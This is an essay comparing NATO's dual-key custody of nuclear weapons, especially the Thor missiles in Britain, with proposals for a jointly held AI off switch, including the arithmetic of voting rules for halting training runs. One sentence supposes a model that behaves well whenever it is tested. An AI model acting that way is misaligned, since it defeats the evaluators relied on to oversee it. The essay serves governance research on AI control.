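# NATO's dual-key control of nuclear weapons as a model for a jointly held AI off switch

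## What dual-key control is, and what an AI off switch would do

Dual-key control is a physical arrangement in which two governments must each act before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. It grew out of nuclear sharing, a wider practice in which allied forces train and equip to deliver American nuclear weapons kept on allied soil. Nuclear sharing began within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in the late 1950s and continues today. A country where the weapons are kept is called a host state.

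Some advocates of an artificial intelligence (AI) off switch now cite these controls as a precedent. The switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means by which a legitimate authority could halt dangerous AI development. Governments will be wary of a switch that a rival holds alone, and nuclear sharing is one of the few cases in which sovereign states have shared control over something this dangerous for decades.

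### Warheads for the allies

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A rocket able to do that could soon carry a warhead to an American city, and Europeans had reason to wonder whether an American president would still fight for Bonn or Paris once Washington was within range. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, expected Soviet leaders to have the same doubt and to test it. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the United States responded by speeding up its plans to deploy nuclear weapons in NATO countries and setting up programmes to train allied forces to use them.

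France had proposed a NATO atomic stockpile in May 1957, a few months before Sputnik, as Dulles reminded President Eisenhower at a meeting of the National Security Council (1957) on 12 December. Dulles explained that existing law would keep the nuclear elements in American custody. Selected NATO units, already trained on the delivery weapons without the warheads, would be stationed alongside the nuclear elements. The head of the US Information Agency warned that people abroad thought Eisenhower was about to beg the allies to take atomic weapons. Eisenhower called this completely erroneous and said the aim was only to assure the allies of American support if they were attacked.

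NATO's heads of government met in Paris four days later. Dulles offered them intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from Europe. According to Time's *The Paris Conference We Arm to Parley*, General Lauris Norstad, the alliance's supreme commander, would assign the missiles to any member that wanted them and that he judged to need them. The United States would also set up stockpiles of warheads in Europe. The allies accepted the stockpiles in principle, and individual governments then negotiated their own terms.

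*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), sets out the division of labour that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted in November. Americans would look after the warheads and control access to them. The host state would provide the storage sites and their external security, and house the American detachment. In a war, the United States would release the warheads to the supreme commander for use by the allied units. Norstad, the supreme commander, was an American general who also commanded American forces in Europe, so he would both receive authority to use the weapons and command the troops who handed them over.

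Turkey's Honest John rockets are an example of this split. The Honest John was an unguided missile with a range of 12 miles, meant for front-line troops. According to the National Security Archive, under the plan the Pentagon approved, Turkey would own the rockets and the United States would keep custody of the nuclear warheads. Neither the Turkish battalion nor the American detachment could fire a nuclear-armed rocket without the other.

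### What American law meant by custody

Custody means possessing a weapon and controlling access to it, and American law reserved it to Americans. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for any person to transfer, acquire or possess an atomic weapon except as section 91 allows. In July 1958 Congress added a subsection to section 91 that lets the president sell, lease or lend an ally the nonnuclear parts of a weapons system, provided that the transfer does not contribute significantly to the ally's ability to design or build a bomb of its own. Nonnuclear parts of the weapon itself may go only to a country that has already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The subsection does not permit the transfer of a complete weapon. Congress also gave itself sixty days to veto any military agreement of this kind.

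The rule excluded even some Americans. In the 1960s the National Guard, the states' part-time forces, manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads on their own Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles. A separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug, which the warhead needed to detonate.

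For weapons in Europe, the Pentagon turned the law into a practical test, which required enough American control that an ally would have to commit "an act of force" to obtain a weapon without authorisation. An ally would therefore have to knowingly break in to seize a warhead, but the test did not require that the break-in fail. The plan also relied on the host country's troops to protect the site against enemies and saboteurs, so the people most able to overpower the American custodians were stationed just outside the fence.

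Custodians met the test most convincingly when they could withhold a part of the weapon. An Honest John warhead normally sat in storage. Crews could fit it to its rocket during an alert if the American commander specifically authorized it. Even then, the custodian kept the nuclear capsule or the arming plug until an authenticated order to fire arrived. The intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, had to launch too quickly for that, so custody of their warheads depended on the agreement between the two governments and on an American officer's control of the launch.

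Members of Congress and the administration disagreed about whether this still counted as custody, though they were all reading the same statute. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, held in 1960 that the United States gave up exclusive custody as soon as it loaded a weapon onto an allied aircraft, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow this. Congressman Chet Holifield thought custody ended at take-off, because an American could guard the aircraft on the ground like a bunker, but "after the wheels are up" the weapon was gone. The Defense and State Departments rejected both views and maintained that the arrangements were already lawful. An AI agreement that uses the word "control" is likely to cause a similar argument, so it would be better to specify which part of the off switch each government physically holds.

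### Four arrangements that people call "dual key"

Writers on nuclear sharing use "dual key" loosely, for anything from a switch in a launch trailer to a telephone call between leaders. The term covers four arrangements that need separate names because they fail in different ways.

A dual key in the strict sense is a device that keeps a weapon from working unless someone from each government takes some action on it. The Thor missiles in Britain are the standard example. The Pentagon agreed with Anderson that the "two-key" feature of such a system gave the two governments joint control of the missile, but it also insisted that the American custodian's power to prevent a launch amounted to full possession of the warhead. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because two keys require both governments to agree to fire but let either one refuse. The American veto satisfied American law,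 and the allied veto satisfied the ally's parliament.

A joint decision is a political promise by two governments to decide together, whether or not a device enforces it. In June 1958 British and American officials agreed procedures for deciding on the use of nuclear forces based in Britain. The procedures covered both the missiles that the Royal Air Force was about to receive and the bombers of the American Strategic Air Command, which carried American crews and bombs. No British officer had a key to the bombers, so if an American president had broken the promise and ordered them to attack without asking London, they would still have flown.

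Consultation is weaker still. One government promises to ask for another's views but remains free to ignore them, and even this can be more than a nuclear power will promise. Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States would share more of its thinking with its allies in NATO's council, but he did not want a duty to consult them to prevent prompt action. He argued that with Nikita Khrushchev leading the Soviet Union, Washington had to be able to respond to a challenge almost at once. Proposals for several governments to confer before responding to an AI emergency face the same objection.

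Last, a host state can withhold its own territory and forces. It can refuse to accept the weapons, or refuse to let its pilots fly or its bases operate when the weapons are to be used. Dulles publicly conceded the first kind of refusal in November 1957, when he said the United States would obviously not force missiles on any country that did not want them, according to the newspaper report *Missile Bases In Europe Planned*. By 1960, France, which had first suggested the stockpile, was refusing to accept the plan, or to admit American nuclear weapons for any forces on its soil, unless it had primary control of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that year's discussions. This kind of refusal needs no special hardware and is hard to override, but it covers only the host's own territory and forces. The United States kept the right to withdraw its air units from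 Britain and base them elsewhere, and a French refusal did nothing to stop a bomber that took off from another country.

A government offered a "dual key" over AI would want to know which of the four kinds it was getting. Only the first kind stops one partner from using jointly controlled weapons when the other objects.

### Training runs, chips and model weights

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, that determine what the model does with whatever a user gives it. To set these numbers, the developer starts with more or less random values and feeds in a very large amount of text or other data. A program measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answer, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole process takes weeks or months of computation and is called a training run.

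The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers spread it over many thousands of specialised AI chips working in parallel. The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-like buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Training usually has two stages. Pre-training uses most of the data and gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and improves particular skills, such as writing software. Once the weights are good enough, the developer deploys the model by loading copies of them onto chips that run it to answer users' requests. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

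To halt a training run, someone has to stop the chips or reassign them. But developers regularly save the model's weights in case of a hardware fault, and those files remain after the halt. An operator who keeps one can resume the run from that point, in the same building or in another with enough chips. A halt therefore lasts only while somebody keeps both the chips and the saved weights out of use.

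If the only copies of a finished model are on the developer's own machines, the developer can switch off access in minutes, with less disruption than shutting down a data centre. If someone has stolen the model's weights, or the developer has published them, other copies can keep running after the official service is switched off, and no authority can be sure of finding them all. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, sometimes with much less computation than the original training needed. Stopping a dangerous model before it is complete is therefore much more useful than recalling it afterwards, which is why proposals for an off switch focus so much on training.

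### The off switch as Barnett and Scher define it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest definition of an AI off switch. It describes the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need "to globally halt all dangerous AI development and deployment" for an extended period, perhaps decades. That authority might be the United States government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states. The definition covers deployment as well as training, both pre-training and post-training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think building superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

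Barnett and Scher distinguish the switch from the Halt, their name for the moratorium it would make possible. Governments could build the switch without having decided on a Halt, and they hope that people who do not share their fears will support the switch for other reasons, such as the risk of terrorists using AI. The switch could also have levels that stop different activities for different lengths of time. An emergency response to one runaway system would require different powers from a pause of some months or a moratorium lasting a generation.

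An AI off switch would work mainly by controlling chips. Training advanced AI takes many of them, large collections are detectable, and few companies can make them. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not last, since better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs and more countries could learn to make their own.

They give two reasons for holding the switch jointly. First, the United States might manage a short pause alone if American developers were far enough ahead, but with a small lead or none, China would have to pause too. Second, an off switch controlled by one party could serve an authoritarian government. They think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that danger. They leave open who exactly should hold the switch and how to balance the risk of false alarms, which could be damaging, against the risk of delay, which they think could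 be fatal.

Barnett and Scher think no historical analogy is perfect. AI development is likely to bring large economic and military gains right up to the point at which it has to stop, and the data centres that could produce a dangerous model have many harmless uses. Their precedents are the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, in which states agreed to give up a technology. Nuclear sharing is a different kind of precedent, because the NATO allies kept the weapons and worked out whose consent would be needed to use them.

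A stored warhead does nothing until people act on it, so adding a second key gives another government the power to prevent its use. A training run, once started, continues until it finishes or somebody stops it. Does a system that requires two governments to consent before a weapon is used suit the task of stopping a computation?

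## Choosing which act needs several consents, training or halting

Requiring consent from two governments can help stop a dangerous computation if the computation needs both consents to run. If both governments must instead agree to stop it, either one can keep it running by refusing.

Under the dual-key system, launching a missile required the consent of both the British and American governments. When Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, announced the agreement on Thor missiles to the House of Commons in February 1958, he said that they would not be launched "except by a joint positive decision of both Governments", according to Hansard (1958), the record of parliamentary debates. Either government could therefore veto a launch by doing nothing. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had already described the American share of this power as "a negative control", according to Hansard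 (1957).

Now suppose that two governments fit a data centre with a stop button that works only when both press it. Both must still consent, but either can keep a dangerous activity going by doing nothing. Designers could easily make this mistake, because "off switch" suggests a button, and adding a second key to a button sounds like a precaution.

### Consent to train and consent to halt

A key holder is a party whose consent the arrangement requires. Under a consent-to-train rule, training may run only while the required key holders agree. Under a consent-to-halt rule, training stops only if they agree to stop it.

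If every key holder gives a definite answer, a rule about how many must consent to training can be rewritten as a rule about how many must consent to halting it, and vice versa. If k of n key holders must approve training, then n − k + 1 refusals stop it, because only k − 1 possible approvals remain. When two governments must both approve, one refusal is enough. With five key holders, stopping training takes three refusals if three must approve, and two if four must approve. If either of two governments can approve training alone, both must refuse to stop it, which is equivalent to a stop button that needs two keys. A treaty that promises "joint control" settles very little unless it specifies k, n and which act needs the approvals.

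The two rules can lead to different outcomes when a key holder does not answer. Suppose that two of five key holders approve of a run, one objects and two are silent. The run stops if training needs three approvals, but continues if halting needs three votes.

Approval to train should also expire and need renewing during the run. A run that looked safe at the start may look dangerous two months later, when the half-trained model turns out to have abilities that nobody predicted. If the key holders approve only the start, they need a separate way to stop the run later, and they must again settle who has to agree to a halt.

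### How often each rule goes wrong

Any rule will sometimes fail to stop a dangerous training run (a missed halt) and sometimes stop a safe one (a false halt). The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines the same two errors in organisations that choose which projects to accept. It compares organisations in which either of two units can accept a project with those in which both must approve it. When the people in both are equally fallible, requiring the second approval keeps out more bad projects but also loses more good ones.

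An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each key holder, judging independently, votes to halt 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. A key holder who could halt runs alone would stop them at those rates.

Suppose each of two governments, judging independently, would halt 80% of dangerous training runs and 10% of safe ones. If halting needs both consents, they stop 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous runs, fewer than either would alone, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones. If training needs both consents, a run continues only when neither government halts it, so they stop 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% of dangerous runs and 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% of safe ones.

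For larger groups, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use the standard formula for the chance that at least k of n independent members vote the same way:

P = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here p is the chance that one member votes that way, and C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j members out of n. If three of five key holders must agree to halt, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them vote to halt a dangerous run are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, for a total of about 94%. The chance that at least three vote to halt a safe run is 0.9%. This rule stops nearly as many dangerous runs as letting either of two parties halt, and it causes about a twentieth as many false halts.

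| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs stopped if one key holder has a stake | At least one false halt in 12 monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1% | 24% | 11% |
| 1 of 2 | 96% | 19% | 86% | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 87% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% | 98% | 64% |

In the fourth column, one key holder is no longer neutral: it has a stake in the run and votes to halt only 30% of dangerous ones. This would usually be the case, since the government whose companies are training the model would almost certainly hold a key. If both of two parties must agree to halt, they now stop 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of dangerous runs. Even if the other party never missed a danger, the pair would stop only 30%. If either party can halt a run alone, they still stop 86%.

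The last column shows the drawback of letting either party halt. Suppose the key holders review a safe run every month for a year. If either of two may halt it, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.81¹², or about 92%. If three of five must agree, it is about 10%. The 92% is probably too high, because a government that found a run safe in March is likely to find it safe in April on much the same evidence. But a rule that interrupted even half of all safe runs would lose most of its supporters within a year.

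Repeated review also gives the key holders more chances to stop a dangerous run. The pair that stops only 24% of dangerous runs at the first review would stop 56% within three reviews if each review were independent of the others, though training might be over by the third.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures assume that the key holders err independently. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a large enough committee would make almost no errors, and only the cost of evaluating each project keeps committees small. But five governments that read the same testing laboratory's report would tend to make the same errors. If their judgements matched perfectly, every rule in the table would stop 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, just as one government deciding alone would.

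Partial overlap in the key holders' judgments also weakens the rule considerably. If they share a single verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the three-of-five rule stops 87% of dangerous runs instead of 94%, and its false halts rise from 0.9% to 5.4%. The gain from having five key holders depends on each having separate evaluators, with their own access to the model and their own tests. Even separate evaluators would not help against a model that behaved well whenever anyone tested it, because all five would reach the same wrong verdict.

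### How much worse a missed halt has to be

The choice of rule also depends on what each error costs. Sah and Stiglitz combine the costs in one number:

β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁

For AI, α is the share of runs that are safe, z₁ is the benefit of completing a safe run and z₂ is the harm from completing a dangerous one. If β is above 1, allowing runs at random would on average do more harm than good. Majority rule is best when β equals 1 and members are as likely to approve a dangerous run as to reject a safe one. When β is above 1 and members are more likely to approve a dangerous run than to reject a safe one, the best rule requires at least a majority of approvals and moves towards unanimity as β grows.

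The key holders in the example do lean that way, since they let through 20% of dangerous runs and object to 10% of safe ones. Letting either of two key holders halt a run, instead of requiring both, stops 32 more of every 100 dangerous runs and 18 more of every 100 safe ones. The change is worth making if β is above 18/32, or about 0.56. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, a missed halt must be at least 56 times as harmful as a false one for the change to be worthwhile.

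With five key holders and the same share of dangerous runs, a majority is the best rule when a missed halt does between about 4 and 140 times as much harm as a false halt. Above 140 times, any two key holders should be able to stop a run. A single refusal should be enough only above about 5,000 times.

Someone who expects a missed halt to end in human extinction, as Barnett and Scher fear, will put the ratio far above 5,000, while someone thinking of a damaging but recoverable cyberattack may put it in the hundreds. The two could agree on all the evidence about a particular run and still want different rules, so negotiators would do better to argue about the ratio openly than to leave it unstated in a dispute about voting. They can also partly control the harm from a false halt. A run can resume from its saved weights, so ending the halt quickly limits the loss to time on expensive chips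 and perhaps a lead over a rival.

### What silence should mean

Launching Thor missiles required a joint decision by both governments, so silence from either one counted as a refusal. Hansard records that Sandys promised special arrangements for rapid consultation, but if the consultation failed, the missiles would not be launched. This default did no harm in peacetime, because nobody wanted to fire them. It would have done serious harm only in a war, if one government had stopped answering while the other was under attack.

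Data centres operate every day, so the same default would be much more disruptive. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each key holder has a 5% chance of failing to answer in a given month for reasons unrelated to the run, such as a change of government, a quarrel over another treaty or a broken communications link. If both of two key holders must renew their approval every month, there is a 71% chance that a failure to answer will interrupt a year-long run. If three of five approvals are enough, so that two key holders can be absent, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

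Treating silence as consent would avoid the interruptions, but a key holder with a stake in the run could stall by asking for more information until the training was finished. This rule would also make the halt least dependable in a crisis, when governments are overloaded and communications may fail.

Designers can soften the consequences when a party doesn't respond, without treating silence as consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that enforce a set of agreed rules. If the current rules expire without renewal, the chips fall back on a more restrictive "baseline ruleset", which still allows any computation on a small enough scale. A missed renewal would then stop a large training run without affecting small users.

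If each approval lasts a month, failing to renew it may take a month to have any effect, so an explicit refusal should work at once. Shorter approvals would reduce that delay but create more deadlines that a busy ministry could miss. Engineers have no working system to show them the right interval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run, and listed how to treat an unresponsive signatory among the open questions.

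### The "start switch" and the nuclear comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known proposal for consent to train. It suggests dividing control of a metaphorical "start switch" among several parties, or giving it to a third party. AI chips would begin a large job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. The signatories might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" could cover running finished models as well as training them. The paper calls the idea speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

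This is the strictest form of consent to train, in which every key holder must sign (k equals n). The run cannot start if even one of them refuses or fails to respond. As described, though, the signatures control only the start of a job. To stop a run they had approved by mistake, the key holders would need permissions that expire.

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, which they describe as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. A PAL is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until the right code is entered. The comparison holds for the default, since a locked weapon stays locked if nobody acts. It is weaker on the number of parties, because the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines a PAL by the coded input it requires, and anyone who holds the whole code can supply that. The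 American government could use such a lock to control a weapon on an ally's aircraft without giving the ally any say. In NATO, the second consent came from a procedure under which American custodians were to hand over a weapon only after a valid order had come through both the alliance's commanders and their own. NATO's dual key is therefore a closer precedent than the PAL for an AI switch held by several governments.

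Launching American land-based missiles works more like a vote. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the US Air Force, that a Minuteman missile needs launch votes from two separate crews, so no crew can launch alone. If one crew tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it.

The president alone decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. Everyone else, including the missile crews who vote on a launch, checks only that the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the aim is for a weapon always to detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. AI key holders would have to judge for themselves whether a run was dangerous, on ambiguous evidence and with different interests at stake. Decades of reliable launch procedures therefore offer little guidance on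 how often the key holders would be wrong.

Veto-holders would also need to know far more than a missile crew, which can check a code without understanding the war plan. Sastry and colleagues point out that a veto-holder must know the relevant features of a training run, some of which are commercial secrets. A developer will want to tell a rival government as little as possible, and a veto-holder who knows too little can only refuse out of caution or approve on trust. Sastry and colleagues propose carefully limiting what developers must disclose, and researching mathematical proofs that could confirm a claim about a run without revealing the details behind it.

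### The objection that vetoes block progress

Sastry and colleagues also raise the main objection to their own proposal, which is that requiring many consents gives "enormous power" to each party with a veto. The requirement does spread power, because no single actor can impose a huge risk on everyone else. But they note that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable changes, including some that the vetoes were supposed to promote.

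Both halves of this worry follow from the same mathematics. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some random error, so the most optimistic member decides for the group. If each has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples p is about 16%, and with only four members the chance is about half. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did.

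AI training is in this position wherever a developer needs nobody else's approval. If every party must approve, the error runs the other way, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the others support. They recommend that members take this into account when voting, so a key holder should ask, before using a veto, how likely it is to be right if it is the only one objecting. In one version of their model, four people who can each act alone should do so only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. By symmetry, four veto-holders should object only if the harm looks that large. This advice assumes that errors in each direction are about equally bad. Where a missed halt could be catastrophic, a veto-holder has reason to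 object to a smaller apparent harm.

A majority vote is simpler, and in the model it does nearly as well as a decision made with perfect knowledge. The result follows the middle opinion, so one reckless or obstructive member cannot decide it. For an AI switch, this suggests rules such as requiring consent from three of five key holders, or allowing an objection that the other key holders can overrule, as Minuteman crews can.

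Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, uses that concession to defend acting alone. But most of those mavericks could have been wrong without doing much harm outside their own field. Although their record is good evidence against vetoes over ordinary research, it is poor evidence about a training run whose failure might be irreversible.

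That distinction suggests keeping the veto narrow. Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards that include exempting small-scale computing, requiring permission in advance only where paying for the damage afterwards would be inadequate, and reviewing the thresholds at least once a year. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A veto over the largest training runs would leave almost all computing alone, but it would cover the part that companies and governments are now most eager to expand.

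*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the veto can be a benefit, because if advanced AI could endanger everyone, all the major stakeholders should arguably have to consent to its development. According to the paper, this is more feasible if the veto applies only to chips used for research and development, so that a government blocking a training run can't also shut down another country's hospitals or power grid. Even so, the paper predicts that major states would find an indefinite ban on their own frontier research unacceptable.

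NATO governments did not face this difficulty in the same form, because an ally that refused to fire a missile was not holding back anyone's economy. A state blocked for years by one rival's refusal has a strong reason to leave the agreement and train on chips that the others do not control. One compromise is to let a single key holder pause a run for a few weeks, after which it must persuade others to keep the run stopped. The designers would still have to decide what happens if nobody has voted when the pause ends. If the run resumes automatically, any longer halt again requires several consents.

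## How the Thor missiles in Britain made each consent physically necessary

Whoever controls the equipment can ignore a rule that several parties must consent, unless the equipment enforces it. The 60 Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated from 1959 to 1963 are the fullest example of two governments building such a rule into a weapon. Each Thor carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and had a range of 1,500 miles, enough to reach deep into the Soviet Union. The missiles stood in groups of three at 20 sites in eastern England.

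### The bargain over the launch clause

Under the agreement of 22 February 1958, printed in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1958), Britain would own the missiles and British crews would operate them. The United States would supply the warheads and keep them in its "ownership, custody and control". Clause 8 excluded the warhead from the meaning of "missile" to keep the two legally separate. Each government would therefore own part of a weapon that was useless without the other part. Clause 7 made any launch "a matter for joint decision" between the two governments.

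Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* describes 18 months of negotiation before the signing. The Labour opposition was attacking the Conservative government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having too little control over them. Ministers asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The word "appear" suggests that they were as concerned with Parliament as with control of the missiles. In late January 1958 a draft technical agreement set out a dual-key procedure for the first time.

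The Americans insisted that the launch clause mention Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which the allies treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan objected that some people would read the draft to mean that the missiles would launch automatically if any ally was attacked. His version kept the reference to Article 5 but put "the circumstances at the time" ahead of it. He also thought the word "indefinitely" would help his critics, so he asked to drop it and proposed a minimum term of five years, after which either government could leave on six months' notice. The final text included all his wording.

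The American draft required a joint decision for "operational use" of the missiles, while Macmillan's version required one only for launching them. This change may have mattered more than either side noticed, because the new wording left out the preparations by which a crew can bring a missile within minutes of firing before anyone decides to launch it. Nothing in Macmillan's letter suggests that he meant to narrow the clause.

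Macmillan worried more about who would operate the missiles. He warned that there would be "hell to pay" if any official on either side mentioned that Americans might man them at first. Eisenhower replied in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1958), promising discretion but calling the question "largely a technicality". He reasoned that the two governments would control the missiles jointly whoever manned them, as they already did the American bomber bases in Britain. The comparison was weak because Britain had only a promise at the bomber bases, while British crews gave it a veto over Thor that did not depend on anyone keeping a promise.

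Members of Parliament wanted to know how the joint decision would work. According to Hansard, Sandys refused to give details but stressed that governments, not military commanders, would make the decision. He added that they would reach it in the same way as under the Attlee-Truman Agreement, an earlier understanding about the American bombers. When one member asked what those arrangements were, Sandys replied only that both governments would have to agree.

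### From two orders to two keys

Each government would have sent its launch order through its own chain of command. The American order would have gone from the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division, based in Britain, to the missile squadrons, and the British order from the Air Ministry through the RAF's Bomber Command. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, both orders were in code and passed through High Wycombe, a town west of London where the 7th Air Division and Bomber Command had their headquarters. One bomb on High Wycombe might therefore have cut both channels. Bomber Command prepared alternative routes so that a subordinate headquarters could take over, but these protected only the British order. The American officer at the launch site would still have needed an order from his own government.

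Each launch crew consisted of a British launch control officer, a console operator, technicians and one American authentication officer, who checked the order from Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment kept and maintained the warheads, received and acted on American orders to release them, ran the American communications and helped to train the RAF.

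A launch took about 15 minutes and had five phases:

| Phase | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The crew checked the equipment and targeting data, and the countdown began |
| 2 | The shelter rolled back and the missile rose to the vertical |
| 3 | Kerosene and liquid oxygen flowed into the tanks |
| 4 | The missile switched to its own power supply |
| 5 | The engines started and the missile lifted off |

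The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Accounts differ on when the officers turned them. According to the Harrington Museum's history, the British officer turned his key at the very start, and the American officer turned his from "Peace" to "War" in phase 4. Twigge and Scott, citing a former launch control officer, say the officers used the authenticated codes and turned the keys in phase 5. In both accounts, the crew could raise and fuel a missile before the American key was needed.

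Either officer could prevent a launch by not turning his key. Neither government could stop a missile after launch, because Thors equipped for war did not carry the self-destruct system fitted to test missiles. The two governments therefore had to consent together only once, at the moment of launch, whereas the parties sharing an AI off switch would have to keep renewing their approval of a training run for weeks.

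The keys also could not show that the two governments had consulted each other, only that two officers had received what looked like valid orders. If the president and the prime minister had each ordered a launch without speaking to the other, the missile would still have fired. The consultation that Sandys promised Parliament depended entirely on procedures outside the launch site.

### How the need for speed ended separate storage

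The planners first meant to store the warheads centrally and fit them to the missiles only in a crisis. This would have been the most convincing form of custody, but it was slow. With the warheads at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, the missiles would take 57 hours to become operational. Storing the warheads at the four main missile bases would cut that to 24 hours. With the warheads already on the missiles, the crews could launch in 15 minutes.

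Stuart Symington, an American senator, was unhappy enough with the slower figures to threaten to complain to Congress. The Air Ministry also wanted the warheads fitted. The British government hesitated, partly because lightning might strike an armed missile and cause an explosion, though officials thought the risk small enough to ignore. Then the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses threats for the British government, reported that Britain could expect only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Warheads stored at Lakenheath would arrive more than a day too late, and getting even those at the main bases ready would take the full 24 hours. The air minister told the defence minister that Thor would be "largely valueless" without fitted warheads.

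On 16 May 1960 Senator Anderson, who had challenged the Pentagon's idea of custody, wrote to Christian Herter, by then secretary of state. He found it hard to see how the United States could have exclusive custody of a warhead attached to a missile that another country operated. The "only real control", he said, was "possession of one of the firing keys". If holding one key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally could claim it too, because it held the other key. The decision to fit the warheads came the same month.

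Anderson's reasoning seems sound, since two parties cannot both have exclusive possession of the same object. Ramey, an official of Anderson's committee, concluded in the 1960 paper *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had joint custody at most. The Defense Department had assured Congress in 1958 that it would keep custody of the warheads separate from the aircraft or missile that carried them. According to Ramey, the department did not officially tell the committee about the two-key system until asked. By early 1960 reporters had toured a Thor base and published photographs of the system, although the department still classified it as secret.

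Ramey also suggested that troops from all the NATO countries guard the warheads together, alongside an American force large enough to protect them. The host state would then have neither the means nor the incentive to seize the American key in a military coup. For an AI agreement, this suggests posting staff from several key holders at a site, instead of a single representative whom the operator could push aside.

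Most of the force soon stood close to launch. Under the first readiness rules, issued in July 1960, the RAF kept 40 missiles at 30 minutes' readiness and ten more at six hours. In October 1961 it raised the standard to at least 65% of the force, or 39 missiles, at 15 minutes. It could keep only about 15 Thors at two minutes' readiness at once, because the liquid oxygen propellant froze some components after about two hours and the missile then needed six hours to recover.

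Political procedures were slower to change. In August 1959 the RAF's vice-chief wrote that the Air Ministry was still considering how to bring "the political machinery into line with the readiness of the weapon". A missile that could launch in 15 minutes was of little use if two governments needed an hour to agree. The warheads were moved onto the missiles because storing them separately caused delay, which military planners could measure much more easily than the loss of control. An AI agreement that kept an essential component away from the data centre would face the same pressure to move it on site as soon as the operator could show the harm caused by the delay.

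### An accidental arming, and whose veto was stronger

In 1960 a British launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The American veto was supposed to depend on a key that only an American could turn. Douglas, the company that built the missile, and the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault in every Thor. Both governments played down the incident.

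Sandys had told Parliament in 1958 that the weapon's design made an accidental launch impossible. The 1960 incident did not disprove this, because arming a warhead does not launch the missile. But in September 1962 the British defence minister learned on a visit to the United States that a certain combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles simultaneously. According to Twigge and Scott, the problem had apparently gone by the time of the Cuban missile crisis the following month.

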